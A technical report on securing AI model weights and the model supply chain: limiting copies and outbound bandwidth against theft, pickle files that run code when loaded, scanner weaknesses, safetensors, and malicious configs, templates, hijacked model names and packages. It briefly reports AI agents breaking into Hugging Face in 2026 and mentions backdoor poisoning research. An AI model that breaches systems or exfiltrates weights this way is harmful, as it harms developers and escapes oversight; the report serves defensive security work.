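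Engineers then convert the chosen weights to the format that the inference software uses, often quantizing them in the process. The conversion can leave temporary files on the machine that ran it. The quantized version also saves a thief the work of compressing the weights.

At two bytes per weight, the invented model takes up 800 GB, so it fits on a single server with eight GPUs of 141 GB each. A service with 1,000 such servers therefore has 1,000 complete copies in GPU memory. Local disks probably hold more, because fetching the model over the network slows down every restart. Disk encryption doesn't protect the copies in GPU memory. One way to protect those is confidential computing (hardware that shields data in use from the rest of the machine).

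Some of these servers may belong to a cloud company. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, protection against dishonest employees, and approval before anybody deploys a model. A developer that builds its own data centres has more control but also more work. For this reason, Anthropic added physical data centre security to its published security goals in October 2026.

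### Archives and deletion

Retiring a model usually means customers can no longer call it, but the developer may keep the weights for years. Researchers want old models for comparison, and engineers want to be able to roll back to them if a new model has problems. A stolen copy of a retired model would still work, though it may be less capable than newer models.

Deleting weights is an ordinary data-disposal problem, except that copies can be in unusually many places, including backups, the disks of inference servers, researchers' branches and the cloud partner's storage. A company can encrypt each stored copy and later destroy the key, which makes the copy unreadable without anyone having to find the disk. Destroying the key doesn't affect any copy that a researcher decrypted and saved elsewhere. Recording each copy's origin, owner and expiry date when it is made is much easier than reconstructing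 them at the end. Broken disks also need attention, and Anthropic's controls include procedures for securely destroying storage media.

If a copy of the weights is stolen, the company will want to know which copy it was. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a watermark that could identify the copy, though it can't prevent the theft. They made very small changes to some of the weights in one layer to encode a time and a location. The mark was still readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it.

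### Fewer copies and fewer people

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is an influential source of advice on protecting weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies, and lists 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights. RAND expected security experts to be familiar with most of them. One is to find an additional copy with weaker protection, which is why the number of copies matters.

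RAND sorted the defences into five levels according to the attacker they should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. The advice on copies and access gets stricter at each level:

- At level 2, weights stay on servers and never on laptops. The company brings all copies together on a limited number of monitored systems.
- At level 3, fewer people have access. Those who do work with the weights through software designed to make copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval.
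- At level 4, the company isolates the weight storage, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it.

RAND calls centralisation of weights a prerequisite for many other controls. That seems right, since a company can't monitor access to copies it doesn't know about. But reinforcement learning and large serving fleets need working copies in many places, so the weights can't all stay in one location. A realistic version would keep the master copies in one controlled store, let only approved software make working copies, and delete those automatically when a job ends.

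The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND didn't test whether level 3 security stops the criminal groups and dishonest employees it is meant to stop. The experts also disagreed, mostly about the strongest attackers. RAND presents the levels as a starting point, not a complete standard.

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. An attacker therefore can't get the weights by taking over one account. However, Anthropic's 2025 standard explicitly doesn't cover attacks by states that specifically target the company or by "sophisticated" insiders. It defines these insiders as people who have or can request access to the systems that process weights, so they are also the people best placed to copy them.

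### Which research needs the weights themselves?

According to RAND, most uses of a model don't require free access to read its full weights. This is clearly true of customers, who use the model through an API. Researchers inside the company are harder to generalize about because their needs vary widely.

A researcher who writes test questions, looks for ways around safeguards or compares prompts needs only the model's answers. Measuring the loss on a document also requires the probability of each token, which an API can return. Researchers could also fine-tune through an API, as some customers do. These researchers could all do their jobs without being able to open a weight file.

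Researchers who study a model's inner workings need more data, because they examine the vectors that pass between layers. The largest K2 model produces 6,144 numbers per token at each of its 61 layers. At two bytes each, that is about 750 kilobytes per token, so recording them for a million tokens produces about 750 GB, nearly as much as the model's 758 GB of weights. A strict limit on outgoing data would block a transfer that large. The analysis therefore has to run next to the model and send back only its results, which is awkward for a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for.

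Other tasks have to use the weights directly. Examples are developing a new quantization method, merging several models by arithmetic, and finding out why a training run produces impossible numbers. Even for these tasks, only the program has to read all 400 billion weights, and the person may only need to see a score or a few hundred suspicious values. A company could run the program in a closed environment and check what leaves it. Debugging would be slower, and somebody would have to maintain the environment.

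Many experiments don't involve the leading model, because researchers often try a new design on a small model first. RAND left research on smaller models out of the environments it wanted to protect. Staff can reasonably guard small models' weights less strictly, unless the design itself is secret.

An interface doesn't rule out model extraction, and each feature researchers ask for gives an attacker something else to try. But a thief with a researcher's password would have to extract the model through the interface a little at a time instead of copying a folder.

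### Limits on outbound traffic

Weights take longer to steal than most valuable files, which are small enough for a thief to send out in seconds. Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls to protect its weights. The one it singles out as more specific to this purpose is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever method they used.

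At two bytes each, the invented model's weights total 6.4 trillion bits. If the limit is 10 megabits per second, sending them takes 640,000 seconds, or 7.4 days. The table's final column assumes the security team has a 10% chance of noticing the theft each day it continues.

| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 10 Mbit/s | Chance of discovery before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resumable checkpoint | 4.8 TB | 44 days | 99% |
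| Weights at 2 bytes each | 800 GB | 7.4 days | 54% |
| Weights at 4 bits each | 200 GB | 1.9 days | 18% |
| Weights at 1.15 bits each | 58 GB | 13 hours | 5% |

A team that based its limit on the size of its stored checkpoints would overestimate its safety, because most of that size is optimizer state, which a thief can leave behind. The team would also have to assume that the thief will compress the rest. Compression to 4 bits is routine, so 200 GB is a sensible starting point for the invented model.

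It is uncertain how much further a thief could compress the weights. Brown and colleagues compressed models much more than usual and then repaired the damage with further training, which a thief could do after the theft. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. At about 1.5 bits per weight, the score of a model with 7 billion weights fell much further, from 70.5% to 48.5%, but that model received only a twentieth of the repair training. The researchers suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion weights, but they measured only how close the restored weights were to the originals and didn't test what the restored model could do. A cautious team would allow for a thief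 compressing weights to 1 or 2 bits each, though the study didn't show this working on a model of the size the team has to protect.

The limit can't be as low as the security team would like, because customers' answers leave by the same route. If a token averages four characters, 10 megabits per second is enough for about 6,000 simultaneous replies at 50 tokens per second. To make stealing 200 GB take 90 days, the company would have to lower the limit to about 0.2 megabits per second, enough for fewer than 130 replies. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who receives images, speech and half an hour of video a day as well as text takes nearly 40,000 times as much data as one who reads ten pages of text. They suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce these media, so that only text has to leave the protected servers.

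*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that companies compress their outgoing replies. Text compresses much better than weights, so a company that does this can set a stricter limit on outgoing data without turning customers away. The paper also suggests a more radical arrangement in which a weaker model writes the reply and asks questions of the most capable model, which sends back only a few bits.

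Limits on outbound bandwidth don't stop an employee from carrying 200 GB out on a memory stick. They also do little to protect small models, since the smallest K2 model, at 2.2 GB, could be sent out in about half an hour at 10 megabits per second. Reinforcement learning across two data centres needs far more bandwidth than that, so the link between them has to be exempt, and both sites then need equally good protection.

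Anthropic called its own limits preliminary in 2025 and expected to lower them over time. Setting a limit at any level required its staff to find out what data was leaving their systems and why, which had already helped them detect and respond to other problems.

### Cutting the connection

A company could also keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026, after initial discussions, that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. But by 19 October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and run real workloads in them to measure the effect on productivity. The prototypes didn't focus on reaching that level of physical security, and the public update gives no figure for the lost productivity. The company planned to put some inference systems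 in isolated environments "in the near future".

The same update describes a prototype that checks whether outgoing text came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic presents this as a way to detect tampering with the model's output. It could also support limits on outbound data, because a thief inside the system might disguise stolen data as ordinary replies. Brown and colleagues cite work suggesting that this kind of checking makes such disguises harder.

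These are one company's accounts of its own security, so they are weak evidence of how well the measures work and no evidence of what other developers do. But they show that in late 2026 a developer with a strong reason to isolate its weights was still working out how.

### What doesn't fit in one file

A thief may want the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper, rather than a model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's work to these insights. The same insight may be in source code, a design document, a chat message and a dozen people's heads at once. A page of text contains about 24,000 bits, so it could be sent within the limit of 10 megabits per second in a few thousandths of a second. Someone might also learn an insight by overhearing a conversation at a party.

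A thief can run a model immediately with stolen weights, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A criminal group would therefore usually prefer the weights, while a rival developer might well prefer the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the weights also reveal some of the techniques used to train them. Files stored with the weights can reveal more. A settings file gives the number and size of the layers, and training logs may record the learning rate and the mixture of data, so it makes sense to protect these files as well as the checkpoints.

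The main recommendation is to divide up the knowledge so that fewer people and systems have all of it. This slows research more than restricting access to weights does, because researchers make progress partly by talking to each other. At the two highest of the report's five levels, a company would need isolated facilities, staff vetted to government standards, and restrictions on travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without a government's help. The report doesn't recommend these levels to everyone, and a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

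Like the 2024 report, this one depends on expert opinion, in this case from 20 people. They rated bribery, careless conversation and other routes through people as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, including the weakest. The report's two lowest levels are mostly ordinary good practice. Experienced security staff have dealt with trade secrets in people's heads before, but they will need researchers to tell them which few lines of a long document are worth stealing.

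## Why can loading a model file run an attacker's code?

When training restarts after a failure, the software loads the latest checkpoint. In many formats, the checkpoint contains instructions as well as numbers, and the software executes those instructions when it loads the file. An attacker who has altered them can make the machine do almost anything. A researcher who downloads a model from Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, faces the same risk. The hub hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

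The usual cause is pickle, a format built into Python, the main programming language of machine learning. Pickle can save nearly any Python object from memory to a file (serialization) and turn the file back into an object (deserialization). Python's *pickle* documentation warns that the format is not secure and tells programmers to load only data they trust.

### A file that is a program

A pickle is a program for a very simple imaginary computer that Python simulates when it loads the file, as a comment in Android's copy of Python's source code explains. The computer keeps a stack of objects, and most instructions put something on top or take something off. It runs the instructions in order, without loops or branches. The object on top at the end is the result.

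The harmless program below has six instructions, which *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules* explains. It applies Python's `len` function, which counts the characters in a piece of text, to the word "checkpoint".

| Instruction | What Python does | The stack afterwards, bottom first |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `builtins len` | Finds the function called `len` and puts it on the stack | `len` |
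| MARK | Marks where the function's inputs begin | `len`, mark |
| STRING `'checkpoint'` | Puts the text on the stack | `len`, mark, `'checkpoint'` |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the mark into one group | `len`, (`'checkpoint'`) |
| REDUCE | Takes off the function and the group, calls the function on the group, and puts back the answer | 10 |
| STOP | Ends the program and returns the top object | |

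Loading this file gives the number 10, although the file doesn't contain that number. Python computed it by running a function named in the file.

GLOBAL can name any function Python can find on the machine, including one that passes commands to the operating system. If that function replaced `len` and a command replaced "checkpoint", the same six instructions would run the command. It would run during loading, before anyone had used the model, with all the permissions of the program that loaded it. The imaginary computer's lack of loops doesn't prevent this, because the functions it calls can do anything Python can.

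Harmless files need these instructions too. When pickle saves an object, it stores the name of the object's class (its type) but not the class's code, so programmers can fix a bug in the code and still load old files. To rebuild the object, Python has to import the class by name, create an empty object and fill in the saved values. Some objects also need a function call. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. The pickle contains the name of a function that reads weights and, as the function's input, the name of the weights file. REDUCE calls the function, just as it called `len`.

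Python therefore can't drop the calling instruction without breaking files that people rely on. In version 2.3, released in 2003, its developers stopped suggesting that untrusted pickles might be safe to load. They explained in a comment that nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee their safety.

### Why models ended up in this format

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng et al., 2026) attributes pickle's popularity in machine learning to how easily it saves and restores complicated objects. A checkpoint for resuming training, for example, has to hold grids of weights, the optimizer state, the step count and various settings, all in different kinds of Python object. With pickle, a researcher can save everything in one command without designing a file format. PyTorch's standard commands for saving and loading, `torch.save` and `torch.load`, use pickle internally.

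A current PyTorch model file is an archive containing the weights, which take up nearly all the space, and one small pickle, which is a program that arranges the weights in memory. A security reviewer who has just learned that weights are only numbers can easily miss the program, especially since the file's name often ends in `.bin` or `.pt`, which doesn't indicate that there is one inside.

That program can be tiny. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows two versions of the pickle for a small model. The harmless version has 676 bytes of instructions. The malicious one has 758, because it runs a command that would delete every file on the machine before rebuilding the model. With a less destructive command, the user would get a working model and might notice nothing. According to Kellas and colleagues, researchers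 have found pickles on Hugging Face that steal passwords and keys, or give an attacker remote control of the machine.

### How much pickle is still about

On Hugging Face, a publisher keeps a model's files in a folder called a repository. Kellas and colleagues checked 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained a pickle in March 2025.

The share is much lower among new models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickles in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference from the earlier 45% can't be read as a one-year fall, because the earlier count included repositories of any age and old models can stay popular for a long time. The methods also differ, since Kellas and colleagues went by the endings of file names, whereas Qin and colleagues tested the files for which Hugging Face had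 no scan result. Of those 1,266 suspected pickles, 580 turned out not to need pickle.

Pickles are still common when all uploads are counted, not just the popular ones. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that users added more than 1.3 million pickle files to Hugging Face in two quarters, against about 900,000 in the safer safetensors format. Some of these pickles probably contain no weights, because Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running and training models, automatically saves training settings as a pickle file. A security team at an AI developer should expect to encounter pickles for years, even if every famous new model is released without one.

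### Can a scanner find the malicious files?

A scanner reads a pickle's instructions without running them and finds the functions the file would import. It then checks their names against a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows users the results.

A function's name is often not enough to show whether a file is malicious. Python's `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, is useful in attacks but also appears in those ordinary files of training settings. PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless files in a test by Qin and colleagues. Those harmless files included all 21 recent files that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe". Staff who see this many false alarms will eventually start ignoring the warnings.

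Missed attacks are the more serious problem, and Liu and colleagues looked for them systematically. They tested two open-source scanners, PickleScan and ModelScan, and two online services that Hugging Face used, its own version of PickleScan and one from the security company Protect AI. The researchers found three kinds of weakness:

- **Places the scanners didn't look.** Machine learning libraries can find a pickle inside archives and compressed files, sometimes several layers deep. The researchers identified 22 such loading paths in five libraries, including PyTorch and NumPy. All four scanners missed 19 of them.
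- **Files that stopped the scanner.** Nine kinds of malformed file made scanning software fail with an error while the machine learning library still loaded the file. Seven of the nine got past every scanner.
- **Functions that weren't on the lists.** Many respectable functions in Python and its common add-ons call a dangerous function internally. The researchers found 133 that an attacker could use. The best scanner, Protect AI's, missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all.

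The exact percentages may be out of date, because Protect AI has improved its service since the tests in response to some of the reports. The third weakness will be the hardest to remove because nobody can list every function that might do harm in a language with hundreds of thousands of published packages, just as nobody can list every phrase that might redirect a chatbot.

Fixing the libraries instead of the scanners is also complicated. Keras's developers closed a loading path that Liu and colleagues reported, but the team behind TorchServe, which runs PyTorch models as a service, replied that the one in their software was an intended feature. Nvidia closed one path in its NeMo toolkit but delayed closing the other for a year because doing so would have made the software unusable.

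A scanner may also fail to reach a verdict. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source scanners on 135 groups of artificial files, 70 of them malicious. ModelScan's verdicts were always right, but it reached one for only 67 groups. It failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious groups, so a company that let a file through whenever the scanner raised no alarm would have accepted most of the attacks. ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Some of those 60 alarms were defensible, since the harmless files contained instructions that a cautious company might want to block, but a scanner that flags almost every file doesn't help a company decide which ones to load.

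Newer scanners check how a file uses a function as well as the function's name. Qin and colleagues built one that follows the stack through the whole program and judges each suspicious call in context. In their own test, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. That is a big improvement, but the malicious files used attacks the researchers already knew about, and an attacker can keep trying new files on a published scanner until one passes. For now, a scanner's alarm is a good reason to reject a file, but a file that passes may still be malicious.

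### Restricting what a pickle can call

A safer approach is to let the pickle run but allow it to import only a short list of functions. Python lets programmers replace the step that looks up functions by name with one that refuses anything not on the list. PyTorch calls its version weights-only mode. Passing `weights_only=True` to the loading command turns it on, and it has been on by default since version 2.6. It permits the few functions needed to rebuild grids of numbers and ordinary containers for them, so the `len` example above would fail at its first instruction.

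Some harmless models also fail to load in weights-only mode. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickles. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that the mode doesn't permit. Users had downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in one month. PyTorch lets users permit more functions, but they have to work out for themselves which ones are safe. Library developers often avoid this work by switching the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this to load its own models, and so does NeMo. Someone using the latest PyTorch can therefore be unprotected without knowing it. Searching a company's code for `weights_only=False` quickly finds places where the protection is switched off, but it won't find other libraries that load pickles with their own commands.

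The restricted mode has also had a serious flaw. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) records that, before PyTorch 2.10.0, an attacker could write a checkpoint that corrupted memory even when loaded in weights-only mode, and might then run code. *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), in OSV's database of open-source software flaws, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. PyTorch hadn't properly checked some of the file's instructions, or whether the amount of data in the file matched the amount declared. The attack didn't need a forbidden function, so a stricter list wouldn't have stopped it.

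Security staff already know to fix a flaw like this by installing the new version everywhere. That may be harder than usual on a research cluster, where teams sometimes keep an old version of PyTorch so their experiments remain comparable. An inventory of PyTorch versions would show which machines still have the flaw.

### A separate list for each library

The standard list is too short for some models because the same list is used for every library. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which makes a separate list for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to find which classes and functions a harmless model of that type could need. The list separates what a pickle may import from what it may call. For the image recognition library YOLOv11, it allows 1,816 imports but only 61 calls. If a file imports something not on the list, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and raises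 an error only if the program tries to use the placeholder.

The researchers compared four defences on 336 files, 84 of them malicious. ModelTracer, one of the two scanners they compared, loads a file and watches what happens. Loading the file can run an attacker's code, so using ModelTracer on an important machine is risky.

| Defence | Malicious files stopped, out of 84 | Harmless files accepted, out of 252 |
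|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless files, and weights-only mode loaded 62.3%. Weights-only mode did worse here than in the survey of repositories because a quarter of the harmless files came from two versions of YOLO, and it couldn't load any of them. PickleBall also failed to load most of the YOLO files, mainly because they use inconsistent names for the same classes. Without the YOLO files, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189, or 96%.

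The 84 malicious files that PickleBall stopped were a limited test, because earlier scanners had found 82 of them on Hugging Face and nobody had written them with PickleBall in mind. An attacker who knew which functions PickleBall permits might be able to do damage by combining them in an unexpected way. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but don't rule one out. They also had to edit the code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it.

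This method might be more useful to an AI developer than to a member of the public, because it requires the source code that defines the model, which a company has for its own models. Making a list took 9 to 30 seconds per library, so the company could make a new one whenever its code changed.

### Safetensors, a file with no instructions

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to remove the problem instead of guarding against it. A safetensors file has three parts, which a small example can show in full. The invented model at the start of this report had two output weights for each of four tokens, or eight numbers. At two bytes each, they would fit into a file of 86 bytes:

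| Part | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the header | 8 bytes | The number 62 |
| Header | 62 bytes | A description of the numbers, in a text format called JSON |
| Data | 16 bytes | 1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.0, −0.5, 0.0 |

The header would look like this:

`{"output":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

It gives the grid's name, the type of number (16 bits each), the shape (four rows of two) and the position of the grid in the data. The loading program copies the numbers into a grid of that shape. If somebody changed the name "output" to the name of a dangerous function, the grid would have that name but the function wouldn't run, because the program never looks up functions by name.

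A file this simple also loads quickly, and a program can read one grid without reading the rest. According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), many of the best language models now come as safetensors by default. Owners of older models are converting them more slowly. Hugging Face offers a tool that makes a safetensors copy of a model and proposes it to the owner, but Casey and colleagues found that most owners ignored the proposal.

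Safetensors stops a file from running code through its format but protects against little else. A flaw in the loading program could still let a malformed file do damage, as one did in PyTorch, though independent reviewers have audited the safetensors software. The format doesn't encrypt the weights, so anyone who steals the file can read them. It also doesn't detect tampering, so the file remains valid if someone replaces the weights with others of the same shape. The weights may have harmful behaviour trained into them, and a model may come with separate code that is as dangerous as any pickle.

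A repository that contains safetensors files may also contain pickles. Publishers sometimes keep the old copy for people with older software, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned models that came with a pickled file of training settings. Security staff should check which file a program opens.

Converting a pickle to safetensors normally involves loading the pickle once. If the pickle came from outside the organization, the conversion should happen on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing, and only the safetensors file should leave that machine.

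The main drawback of safetensors for checkpoints is that it can't store arbitrary Python objects. The weights and the optimizer's running averages are grids of numbers, so they fit the format, and the step count and settings could go in a separate JSON file. But an engineer has to write and maintain the code that splits up the checkpoint this way, which is probably why many teams still use pickle for files they think nobody else will access.

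### When the pickle never becomes a file

Programs also send pickles directly to one another. A large model runs on several machines, which have to exchange requests, settings and results. Python programmers can pickle an object on one machine, send it over the network and unpickle it on another with very little code. But the receiving machine then runs whatever instructions the pickle contains. If that machine doesn't check who is sending, an attacker who can connect to it can send a malicious pickle and take control of it, including the complete copy of the weights in its memory.

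In 2025, researchers disclosed flaws of this kind in several programs that run models, including vLLM and Meta's Llama Stack. No model file was involved, so scanning downloaded models or storing weights as safetensors wouldn't have helped. A reviewer has to search the code for places where a program unpickles data from a network connection.

The best remedy is to send messages in a format such as JSON, which can't name functions to call. If that isn't practical, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) recommends signing pickles that pass between systems that don't fully trust each other. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the data, and the receiver checks the code before unpickling anything. This stops attackers who don't have the key, but it doesn't help once an attacker has taken over a machine that holds it, so the servers also need a private network that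 few other machines can reach.

### Who could have changed the file?

In all of these cases, anyone who could have changed a pickle gets the permissions of the program that loads it. For a downloaded model, that includes the publisher, anyone who has stolen the publisher's password, and whoever runs the hub.

If an internal checkpoint is stored as a pickle, any person or program able to write to its folder can run code on the machines that load it. Permission to write is therefore at least as dangerous as permission to read, which companies tend to think about because they worry about theft. Suppose a cluster kept its checkpoints as pickles and restarted as often as Meta's did for Llama 3. An intruder who could only change files in the checkpoint folder would typically wait less than three hours for their code to run on the training machines, where it could read the weights.

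The company can prevent this by storing checkpoints as safetensors and JSON. If it still needs pickles, it can let only the training job write to the folder and have the job sign each file. It can then check the signature before loading the file in weights-only mode on an up-to-date version of PyTorch. A researcher opening a colleague's old experiment should take the same care, because even a trustworthy colleague may have had their account stolen.

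## What can go wrong with models, data and packages from outside?

An attacker with no access to an AI developer's cluster may need only an account on a public website to change a file that the developer will download. Even companies that train their own models download a great deal. Most of their pretraining text comes from the web, some of it through ready-made collections such as FineWeb. They use small models to filter that text and to grade answers, and downloading such a model from a hub is often cheaper than training one. They also run rivals' open-weight models for comparison, and their researchers often install new Python packages.

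A single research project can depend on many publishers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, trained three small models from scratch for *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They still took their training text from FineWeb, their model design from Alibaba's Qwen3, and their training software from Nvidia and two open-source projects.

A downloaded model goes through several steps before it reaches a GPU:

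| Step | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The publisher trains a model, often on text from the web. | The publisher, or a stranger who wrote some of the text, plants a backdoor. |
| Upload | The publisher puts weights, settings, a prompt template and perhaps code on a hub. | Someone steals the account, or registers its name after the publisher deletes it. |
| Storage | The hub scans the files and may convert them to another format. | An intruder changes the files or takes over the converter. |
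| Resale | A cloud company offers the model in its own catalogue. | The catalogue passes on a replacement. |
| Download | A researcher's program requests the model by name. | The program gets a different version from the one that colleagues checked. |
| Loading | Python packages read the settings and build the model. | The settings, the publisher's code or one of the packages runs an attacker's commands. |
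| Use | The model processes text on a GPU. | A trigger in the text activates the backdoor. |

Datasets take much the same route, but they end up influencing the developer's own weights.

### Code and settings that come with the weights

Loading a model can run an attacker's code even if all its weights are in safetensors, because the repository may also contain Python code. New kinds of model often need code that the standard Transformers library doesn't have yet, so publishers include it. Transformers runs this code only if the user passes `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then has all the user's permissions, just as a malicious pickle would. The setting's name indicates the risk, but many model pages include the setting in their example commands, and people copy those.

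Settings files look harmless because they contain no code, only names and values. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explained in January 2026 how attackers could misuse them in three Python libraries: Nvidia's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and a Swiss university. All three used Hydra, a tool that builds objects from descriptions like this:

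`{"_target_": "torch.nn.Linear", "in_features": 2, "out_features": 4}`

Hydra looks up `torch.nn.Linear`, a PyTorch class that holds a grid of weights, and calls it with the two values. This makes a grid of four rows and two columns, the size of the output weights in the four-word example that opens this report. But Hydra will call any function Python can find. If an attacker replaced the target with a function that runs commands, the commands would run as soon as somebody loaded the model.

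Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors files, so a security team could easily have approved them. FlexTok could also read its settings from the file's header. The format worked as intended. The safetensors software returned the settings as text, and FlexTok passed that text to Hydra.

All three libraries now have fixes, and Unit 42 had found no attacks by December 2025. But more than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format, and the flaw seems to have existed since at least 2020. The researchers counted over a hundred libraries used by models on the hub. Almost 50 of them used Hydra, though not necessarily unsafely.

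Hydra's developers responded with a list of forbidden functions, but an attacker can evade it by reaching the same function under another name. Nvidia's fix for NeMo is stronger because it looks up the function and then checks whether the result belongs to a permitted class and module, whatever name the settings file used.

Chat models also come with a prompt template, a short program that combines the developer's instructions, the user's message and the marker tokens into the text the model reads. Most templates are written in Jinja, a language that can run commands unless the surrounding software restricts it. llama-cpp-python, a popular package for running models on ordinary computers, had no such restriction until a fix in 2024, so opening a model file could run commands from its template (CVE-2024-34359).

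A restricted template still determines what the model reads. A malicious one could insert a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a certain word. The model would then seem to have a backdoor even though its weights were clean. Reviewers who know that templates exist can usually read them in full, because most are short.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, attackers used a loading script and a template to break into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes datasets for the hub. The attackers then collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud systems and spent a weekend moving through several internal clusters. The attackers were AI agents, and OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged that its models were involved.

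An intruder with enough access to a hub could replace a model that thousands of companies use. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published packages were clean. These findings don't settle what the intruders could have done. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding that no unauthorised package shipped doesn't show that nobody had the access to ship one.

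When a company first downloads a model from a hub, it can record each file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anything in the file changes. If the hub is later breached, the company can't investigate the hub's internal systems, but it can download the files again and compare their hashes with the ones it recorded. A hash displayed on the hub is weaker evidence, because an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash.

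### When somebody else takes over a name

An attacker may be able to replace a model without breaking into anything. Programs usually request a model by account name and model name, as in `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. If AIOrg deletes its account, Hugging Face lets somebody else register that name.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, tried this on Vertex AI, a Google cloud service with a catalogue of ready-to-run models. They found models in the catalogue whose publishers had left Hugging Face, registered one of the abandoned names, and uploaded a model that would open a connection back to their own server. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the environment it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Google had marked such models as verified, but this only meant that they would run on Vertex AI.

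When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, every program that uses its models normally gets errors, so somebody may investigate. But if the organisation first transferred its models to another account, perhaps because another company had bought it, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and the programs keep working without errors. If an attacker later registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests return the attacker's model.

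Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects containing names that anyone could take over. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking its catalogue every day for abandoned models. That protects Google's customers but not people who download models directly from the hub.

A better defence is to request an exact version. Hugging Face stores models with Git, a version-control system for code, which gives every version an identifier calculated from its contents. If a program requests a model by this identifier, an attacker's replacement won't match and the download will fail. A label such as "v1" isn't enough, because the account's owner can move it to another version. For important models, the researchers recommend keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage. Searching for model names in default settings, comments and example notebooks also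 helps, because people tend to forget about them there.

### Converters and packages

Hugging Face's tool for converting old models to safetensors has to open pickle files from strangers. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious pickle could take over this service and steal the credentials it used to propose converted files to model owners. An attacker could then have sent altered models to other owners in Hugging Face's name, and those models could have been valid safetensors files.

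Many users also download a converted copy from someone other than the original developer, such as a quantized version that fits on a smaller machine. Its hash can't match the original's because nearly every number in the file is different. Unit 42 points out that an attacker would only need to offer a variant of a popular model with some real or claimed benefit. A developer with enough hardware can avoid this risk by downloading the original and quantizing it in-house.

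Python packages are the most familiar of these routes for security staff. In December 2022, PyTorch's developers warned people who had installed that week's test versions on Linux. Those versions needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Somebody had uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and the installation software installed that copy instead of PyTorch's. The malicious package collected files such as the keys people use to log in to servers and sent them to the attacker.

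Two years later, attackers got into the automated system that built releases for Ultralytics, the company behind several YOLO image recognition models. Official versions of its package then installed a cryptocurrency miner. Users who checked the package's name and publisher would have found nothing wrong. A company that had pinned the package's version and hash would have stayed on the earlier, clean release until someone chose to update.

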